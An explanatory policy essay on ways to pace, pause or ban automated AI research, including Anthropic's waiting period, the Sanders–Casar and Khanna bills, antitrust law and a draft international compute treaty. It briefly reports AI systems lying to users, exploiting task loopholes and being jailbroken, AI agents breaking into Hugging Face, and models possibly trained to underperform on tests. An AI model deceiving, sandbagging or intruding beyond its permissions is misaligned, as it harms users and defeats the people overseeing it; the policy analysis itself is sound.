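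A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and it does not require anyone to prove danger first. As an experiment, Anthropic bars each model that advances the frontier from doing research to improve future models for 14 days after training, though the model may do safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days, which would end automatically unless a qualified agency extended it.

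A fixed wait between models slows development proportionally more when research is faster. If each model takes three months to build, a 90-day wait roughly doubles the time between models. If automated research cut the building time to a week, a company could produce 52 models a year without a wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. These estimates are optimistic, because the company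 could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait. It might also refine one model continuously, and someone would then have to decide when a refinement counted as a new model.

A cap on capability growth would limit how much AI systems could improve within a set period. Suppose a regulator let a company's best model, including any it kept to itself, gain up to ten points on an agreed index every six months. A company that had gained eight points by March could gain only two more before July. Each new period would bring a new allowance, so the regulator would not have to declare an emergency or decide when it was over. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, mentions a threshold for the pace of improvement as one possible trigger for action. The pace would be measured with tests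 that models have not yet mastered.

An index that tracks danger and that companies cannot manipulate is hard to find. A company near its limit could train a model to do badly on the test, or improve it in ways the test does not measure. No one can know exactly how much a training run will improve a model until the run finishes. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but companies can get round them with better algorithms. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei concedes that such limits may be "gameable".

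Governments or companies could also pause particular jobs in data centres, such as large training runs and AI research agents, while hospitals and businesses continued to use existing models on the same hardware. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing. Fist and colleagues explain that training usually draws more power than running a finished model, and draws it in large coordinated peaks, so an inspector might tell the two apart with power meters if nobody disguised the work.

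Meters would help less with automated research. An AI agent uses chips in much the same way whether it writes code for the company's own researchers or for a customer, so an inspector would need the company's records to tell the difference. Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments might have to rely on measures as crude as shutting down data centres. Whoever could order a targeted pause would also need a rule for lifting it, such as an expiry date or proof that the company had fixed the fault.

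### The Institute for Progress design

In Fist and colleagues' own design, CAISI, with advice from companies and outside experts, would first specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers from that work to safer uses.

The thresholds could be based on the pace of improvement or on particular dangers, such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or one that can design and make an effective biological weapon with fairly cheap commercial equipment. A threshold for misalignment might be a set amount of harm from AI misbehaviour within a set time. Fist and colleagues offer these only as illustrations.

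The chips and researchers could go to safety research, defences against new AI capabilities, or wider use of existing AI. The increase in use could be substantial, because leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. If a company used 60% of its chips for development and 40% for customers, moving a third of the development chips to customer use would increase its capacity for customers by half.

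Crossing a threshold would require officials to consider this shift but would not trigger it automatically. Fist and colleagues think only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate it. CAISI could make the shift more attractive to companies by paying for their safety teams' computing power, though the subsidy would have to be very large to outweigh the gains from winning a race. The guidelines would also need to specify when the shift ends. The design implies that the restricted research could resume once safety work had dealt with the danger.

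Fist and colleagues set five criteria for any policy that governments adopt in the near term:

- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little or bring clear benefits in any event.
- It should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
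- It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Anthropic's voluntary wait does badly on the fourth criterion, because only the cautious company waits. A law requiring every American developer to wait would fix this within the United States, but it wouldn't bind foreign developers. The power to extend the wait for a particular model would raise the problem described in the fifth criterion.

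### Buying time in advance

The employees, Amodei and Christiano all think that people must prepare a slowdown before they need it. The practical case for this is strong because laws take time to pass and the technology for checking how others use their chips is immature. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. If automated research accelerated sharply, the most dangerous period could be over before anyone had built the tools. AI systems might do much of the safety research, but as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out, it would still matter how much time they had.

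Whether research should slow down today depends on how soon it will produce a dangerous system and how long the necessary laws and tools will take to prepare. Suppose the laws and tools will take 24 months, and research at its present pace will produce a dangerous system in 18. Slowing research by a quarter would postpone that system to month 24, just in time. If the system were 36 months away, the same slowdown would delay useful products unnecessarily. If it were nine months away, the slowdown would gain only three months, and the laws and tools would still arrive a year late.

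Nobody knows these dates. Christiano's evidence that the danger is near includes a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. Over two months, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds, though he has low confidence in the data. This is a good reason to hurry the preparations, but it is little help in estimating how long they will take.

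There are also reasons to save a slowdown for later. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that researchers learn most about dangerous systems from systems that resemble them, so they could learn more from an extra month with a future model than from an extra month with a current one. A lead over rivals can also be used up only once. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months. If American companies gave up six of those months now, they would have two left when a slowdown might matter more.

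A company that has never slowed down cannot be sure it can do so under pressure. A short early slowdown would show whether the rules work while mistakes would still do little harm. The argument for gaining time in advance therefore justifies building the tools for a slowdown now and trying them on a small scale. A large slowdown now would need better evidence that the danger is close. People who already think a takeover is likely will still prefer starting too early to starting too late, because they might not get a second chance after a late start.

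### What a slowdown could cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing automated AI research is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, does not dismiss this concern. Supporters of pacing answer that progress could remain very fast. Fist and colleagues think paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today. Wider use of existing models could also deliver some benefits sooner, but it would not help patients whose cure depends on a more capable model.

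Fist and colleagues are not convinced that pacing would do more good than harm. In August 2026 they found good evidence that AI was taking over research tasks, but only limited evidence that this was speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's tests showed an acceleration, while those of Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, did not. Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare guidelines for a slowdown, but they do not argue that the present level of automation justifies using them. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic weakens the grounds for their doubt about acceleration, but it does not settle whether faster progress is dangerous enough to justify the benefits lost by slowing down.

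A slowdown could also let someone less careful take the lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, while Anthropic has paused new frontier releases and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

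Amodei therefore wants the United States to protect its lead while it slows down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft. He also wants to stop distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Fist and colleagues think such measures could at best extend the American lead to more than two years.

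Whether that is enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that safety research needs many years, far more than the American lead provides, so international coordination will probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a great difference, a domestic slowdown might be enough.

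A regulator with the power to slow every company could also be a danger, because it could exempt one it favoured. An exemption would be most valuable during a sharp acceleration, when a company that kept working for three months might gain several generations on rivals that had to wait. The US government has already intervened in the plans of individual companies. In 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These cases show how much one official decision can affect a company, though they do not show favouritism.

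Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Other critics expect large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply, which would protect Anthropic from new competitors. A waiting period of fixed length, the same for every frontier developer, would leave less room for favours than a power to extend the wait case by case. Congress could also require the agency to publish its reasons and let courts review them. Congress could not remove all discretion, because someone would have to judge whether a new model was too dangerous to release from the wait.

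### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

If no company wants to slow down alone, competitors could agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and Felstead explains that a pact to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like one.

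The antitrust risk depends on how binding the pact is. Section 1 is of little concern to a company that pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement. The risk would be much greater for a formal pact that required companies to notify one another, submit to checks and accept penalties, because the terms that made it effective would also prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

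Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe for people outside the industry, but a company that relied on that possibility would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

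Competition lawyers disagree about how antitrust law would treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law protects them as restrictions supporting a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge believes the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented shared safety procedures as the aim and any delay as a side effect.

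A shared AI safety standard could also become a limit on how much safety companies offer. Carmakers, for example, worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

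Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out several possible changes to antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could amend it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions in response to specific dangers. Congress could also extend the 2015 exemption for sharing cyber threat information to cover risks from frontier AI. This would help companies warn one another but would not clearly let them agree to stop work.

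Other options need no new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies began a public inquiry in February 2026 but had produced no replacement by July. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

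Officials have responded coolly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety, and has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thinks companies don't need a waiver to talk about safety.

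These assurances do not cover an agreement to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which Woodward pointed to, is about exchanging technical information on threats. The statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A statute that required every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way. A statute would also bind companies that refused to cooperate, which an antitrust exemption could not do.

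## The case for a ban or a halt

A slowdown reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to learn how to control superintelligence. If pacing delays superintelligence from 2029 to 2031, somebody still has to know by 2031 how to keep it under control. Supporters of a ban or a halt doubt that anyone will. They want development to stop before superintelligence arrives and to resume only if someone can show that it is safe. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that people racing towards a cliff should brake, and not "just ease up on the gas pedal".

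### Why supporters want a stopping point

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has made the argument in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The paper explains that an automated training process produces an AI system's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numbers or more; developers do not write it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the system made a particular choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have not solved easier problems either. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden material, and the models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their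 tasks.

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching it fail. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Amodei, in arguing for pacing, assumes that researchers can already learn much from today's models. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt is over whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for much stronger ones, and nobody can test that until the stronger systems exist.

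Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, though, and these estimates are opinions, whereas nuclear engineers can base theirs on records of equipment failures.

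If the problem is that nobody can show superintelligence to be safe, the natural remedy is to ban it until somebody can. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher and colleagues also want only to postpone superintelligence, though perhaps for decades. Sanders wants to ban it permanently, which also requires the claim that people should never build something able to overpower them, however good the evidence of safety. The practical difference may be small, since a later Congress could repeal a permanent ban.

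### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Casar in the House the next day.

The bill defines superintelligence as either AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The sponsors seem to have noticed that their first draft was too broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office at the time of the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could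 easily modify to do so. That wording might have banned products already on sale, because today's chatbots arguably match most people across a broad range of written tasks.

The later wording is narrower but still vague. A court would have to decide what counts as a domain, and whether to compare the system with an average person or the leading expert in each field. The definition based on disempowering humanity is no easier to apply, because no examiner can test for that ability directly. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. The bill reduces this problem by requiring companies to submit their plans before development, so they would usually learn the government's view before anyone risked prison.

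Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign that officials would watch for. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because current models already deceive users sometimes, so a flat ban on systems able to deceive could cover most of the industry's products.

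This part of the bill comes closest to addressing an intelligence explosion. In the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he described recursive self-improvement as one of the bill's targets.

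The bill would also pause work on any "advanced" system, which it defines as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Read strictly, the bill would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered flaw. The sponsors want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the department would not yet exist when the pause began.

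The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing weak rules. Congress could prolong it indefinitely by withholding the department's money.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and final approval before releasing a system to the public. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a board of experts would advise the department, which could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Others could be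 banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

Sanders's office justifies this severity partly by pointing out that AI companies said they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and then kept racing. That charge is now less fair to Anthropic, which has since delayed training its next model, though Anthropic itself chose how long the delay would be.

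Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, prefers "a more measured approach".

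The bill went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Like the other AI bills, it will lapse in early January unless it passes before then. Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors in the House, wants its measures at the top of the Democrats' agenda on "day 1". But President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto them, and a Democratic Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

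### Khanna's temporary ban

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a different kind of ban on 28 September. According to Common Dreams, he told CNBC that he planned to introduce a bill banning AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. The ban would apply at least temporarily, until the government had set up safeguards. The details could change once the bill is drafted.

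Khanna's ban would apply to what a system can do, regardless of how much computing power went into it. In one respect this addresses the risk of an intelligence explosion better than the Sanders–Casar pause, because a company could use a small, efficient model to speed up research. But the phrase "without human input" could make the ban easy to avoid. A company could have one employee approve each major step while AI systems did everything else, and research could still accelerate sharply. The 10²⁵ threshold, by contrast, covers too much, because it would stop a large model for medical research as readily as one that designs its own successor.

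Khanna also wants a new agency, with auditors embedded at every frontier developer and reporting directly to it. His criminal penalties would apply to developers who disable safeguards, logging or containment systems, or who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system". Proving that someone knowingly broke a rule is harder than proving they were reckless, the standard in the Sanders–Casar bill, but Khanna's standard would give engineers less reason to fear prison for a mistake.

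### An agreement to postpone superintelligence

A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. The Associated Press calls the possibility that China would carry on alone a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would start immediately, while a treaty might take years. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

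Some politicians elsewhere want a ban too. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The Sanders–Casar threshold is ten times higher, so its pause would cover neither model.

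The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unobserved but could not realistically carry out a forbidden run.

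An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in such changes so that the council can react quickly. Other states could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused might face economic sanctions, and the coalition would try to suppress any of their AI projects that it considered a threat. Scher and colleagues think even a pact that bound both leading countries would fail without worldwide enforcement, because a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

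A small state that withdrew would presumably face the same pressure as one that never joined, so it would gain little freedom by leaving. But no other state could easily force the United States or China to stay, so the agreement would last only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other and each could check that the other was complying.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before any AI system can automate AI research. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, so they want the text ready, with a plan for adopting it in stages, in case governments become alarmed enough to act quickly.

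### How a compute threshold wears away

A fixed limit on training compute becomes more lenient as algorithms and data improve. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. The table shows how many operations a developer would then need to match a model that took 10²⁵ operations when the law came into force.

| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed for the same capability |
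|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about a ninth of the compute, well below the legal limit. A developer who trained up to the limit would get a model as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

The Sanders–Casar bill tries to deal with this by having the department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. If the secretary knew the rate of improvement and divided the threshold by three each year, the limit would keep up with gradual drift, but it could become up to three times too lenient between adjustments. The secretary would also need to know how efficient the best methods were, and companies often keep their methods secret.

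Annual adjustment would fall far behind in an intelligence explosion. Suppose automated research made training ten times more efficient each year while the secretary kept dividing the threshold by three. After two years the threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but developers could match the original model with 10²³, so the limit would be about 11 times too high. Lowering the training threshold also does not restrict models that companies have already trained, or better ways of using them. And a secretary who wanted faster development might raise the threshold.

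Lowering the limit also creates a problem, because each reduction brings smaller companies and university laboratories under the law. This would be particularly difficult under the draft agreement. If efficiency triples every year, then in a little over four years 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now. Anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then do in two weeks what the agreement was meant to prevent, so the coalition would have to tighten the limit on chips too.

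### Restrictions on research itself

A compute threshold becomes less effective as AI methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that improves those methods. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains from a factor of 3 per year to a factor of 1.2, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than twelve years to fall to a tenth, instead of about two. The coalition would prohibit research that contributes to frontier AI development, along with research that could undermine its methods of checking compliance. The rules would first cover certain kinds of machine learning and could later extend to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

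Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and they point to existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But weapons research is easier to separate from ordinary work than AI research is. A method that makes a hospital's AI system cheaper to train could also help someone build a more capable model under the same limit, so officials would have to either forbid useful work or leave gaps in the restrictions.

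A ban on research could also become a ban on publishing ideas. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after others published similar information. Secrecy would be even harder to maintain in machine learning, where researchers all over the world already know the basic methods and have published openly for years. A government could restrict new experiments more easily than the discussion of old ones.

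Researchers might also continue in secret, where nobody would check their work for safety. Scher and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A secret group could think of new algorithms but would struggle to test them at full scale.

How good this answer is depends on whether small trials can predict large results, which also affects how likely an intelligence explosion is. If they can, a secret group could make progress with little hardware, and automated research could accelerate quickly. A research ban would therefore be hardest to enforce when its supporters most want it.

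### Government power and delayed benefits

A halt would give governments a great deal of power. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, one department could decide which companies may build advanced AI and could disable their systems. Under the draft agreement, intelligence agencies would help locate chips, inspectors would have continuing physical access to them, and two governments would write the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they consider the risk smaller than on the present course, because advanced AI could be used for mass surveillance and repression. That comparison depends on how likely such AI is, whereas the controls would exist from the agreement's first day. Expiry dates and court review would limit abuse in countries with independent courts, but would offer little protection in China.

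The agreement would also expose some sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks to avoid extinction.

They also accept that a halt would mean doing without beneficial capabilities. Existing AI would remain available, and Casar stresses that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But a halt lasting decades would delay new cures far longer than the year or two Amodei has in mind.

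Whether a halt would save lives on balance depends on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay meant 20 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths, the same number as 40 years of delay. A halt that removed the danger completely would therefore break even at 40 years. If it only reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would break even at 20 years.

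Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for a halt, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a smaller estimate of the danger would weaken it. The result also depends on whether safety research can advance during the halt. If researchers can learn little more without more capable models to study, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, patients would wait longer for treatments and the risk would be much the same when development resumed.

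## The case for leaving development to companies

Many opponents of a ban, and of milder restrictions, want governments to leave the pace and direction of AI research to the companies that do it. Some think an intelligence explosion is too speculative to regulate, some think officials could not yet write good rules for it, and some fear that any restraint would let China take the lead. Politicians often combine these arguments, but each needs different evidence, and some conflict. For example, someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is science fiction has little reason to fear that China will have one first.

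### Too speculative to regulate

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to maintain the claim in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) that talk of imminent rogue-AI attacks comes largely from "science-fiction anxieties". But a person can accept that current systems misbehave and still think an intelligence explosion is a poor subject for legislation. Nobody has observed one. I. J. Good's dates for the first ultraintelligent machine passed without it, and researchers still have no precise test for when an explosion has begun. Legislators would have to restrict research without being able to describe the event they wanted to prevent. Slower research would harm patients immediately, and its benefit would depend on a forecast.

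People would still have some protection while governments waited. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's task force on AI, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records tomorrow, the hospital could sue and prosecutors could investigate without anyone first having to decide how fast AI will improve.

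Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes most AI regulation but thinks automated AI research is important even though its effects are uncertain. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he compares a cautious forecast with an extreme one. Developers used to release a new model every six to nine months, and began releasing one every three or four months once they learned to train models to reason step by step. On the cautious forecast, automated research would shorten this to one or two months. On the extreme forecast, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to two years of research becoming automated in earnest. Ball expects something in between, but he thinks even the cautious forecast should concern governments.

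Lawsuits come after the harm, so relying on them is acceptable only if people survive to sue and the company can afford the damages. Uncertainty is a good reason to reject an expensive measure whose benefits may never come, but a weak reason to reject reporting, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

### Rules that officials cannot write well yet

Ball accepts that the United States now relies mostly on faith in the developers. They face no binding security standards, and no law requires them to test AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He still opposes imposing such rules now, because he doubts that officials could design them well and thinks a bad attempt would probably make research less safe. He also expects more advanced AI to change what checks are technically possible and what people want from them.

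A law requiring a person to approve every code change, for example, could backfire. At the earlier hypothetical developer, whose AI agents produce 4,000 changes a day, each of the 100 engineers would have to approve 40 a day, four times as many as they can check properly. They would probably start approving changes unread. The law would also stop the company from leaving the simple changes to an AI reviewer.

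For this reason Ball is fairly content that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let companies write their own safety plans. He objects that nobody checks whether the companies follow them. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February, The Midas Project, a campaign group, claimed within a day that the company had broken SB 53 by departing from its own safety policy. No trusted body existed to settle the question, so people argued about it online.

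Ball compares this to a world in which Walmart had to publish its accounts but no auditors existed. In reality, private firms audit public companies against standards written by a private nonprofit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the process. He estimates, with help from an AI system, that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a company's revenue. He wants private, expert organisations to play a similar role for AI under federal oversight. They would check that developers do what they claim and report the results, some of them publicly. They could also help write technical standards and advise the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security.

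This might not need a new law. An insurer could make passing the check a condition of covering some of a developer's legal liability. Ball discloses that he advises an AI insurance start-up and owns a small share of it.

Financial auditing has safeguards that his plan lacks. Auditors measure every company against the same principles, whereas an AI verifier would start by measuring each developer against its own promises, so a developer that promised very little would pass easily. Private auditing has also failed badly when the auditor wanted to keep the client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning consulting fees from it, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Investors trust audited accounts partly because the law requires audits and punishes false reporting.

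Ball is open to legislation, so he is closer to the supporters of mandatory auditing than to people who want no rules. The FRONTIER Act's licensed private verifiers resemble his proposal, though he would probably object to letting them judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related fault in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. The framework's main requirements, including outside audits and comparable reports, depend on groundwork that the proposal does not mention. That is a reason to start the groundwork now, before imposing the requirements.

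The US government has been slow to start. Officials recently renamed CAISI, the centre that tests advanced models, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Ball may be right that officials lack the expertise to write good rules, but they will continue to lack it if the government neglects its own experts.

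### The fear of coming second to China

Trump's main argument against restraint is that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports. The opening of his July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in PYMNTS's *SEC Forms Task Force Promoting ‘Responsible AI Integration’*, had already called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Clayton adds an argument about safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that not being first increases the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first will help the United States deal with them.

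An intelligence explosion would make a lead more valuable. If research ran at ten times its present speed in both countries, the American lead of about eight months would equal 80 months of progress at today's pace, or more than six years. An American government that gave up its lead just before such an acceleration might never recover it.

But the argument assumes that whoever builds the most capable system will control it. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, an American system could be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and hurrying would leave less time to learn how. Clayton's claim is much more persuasive about misuse, such as a foreign government using AI to hack into power stations, because a country with better AI could build better defences.

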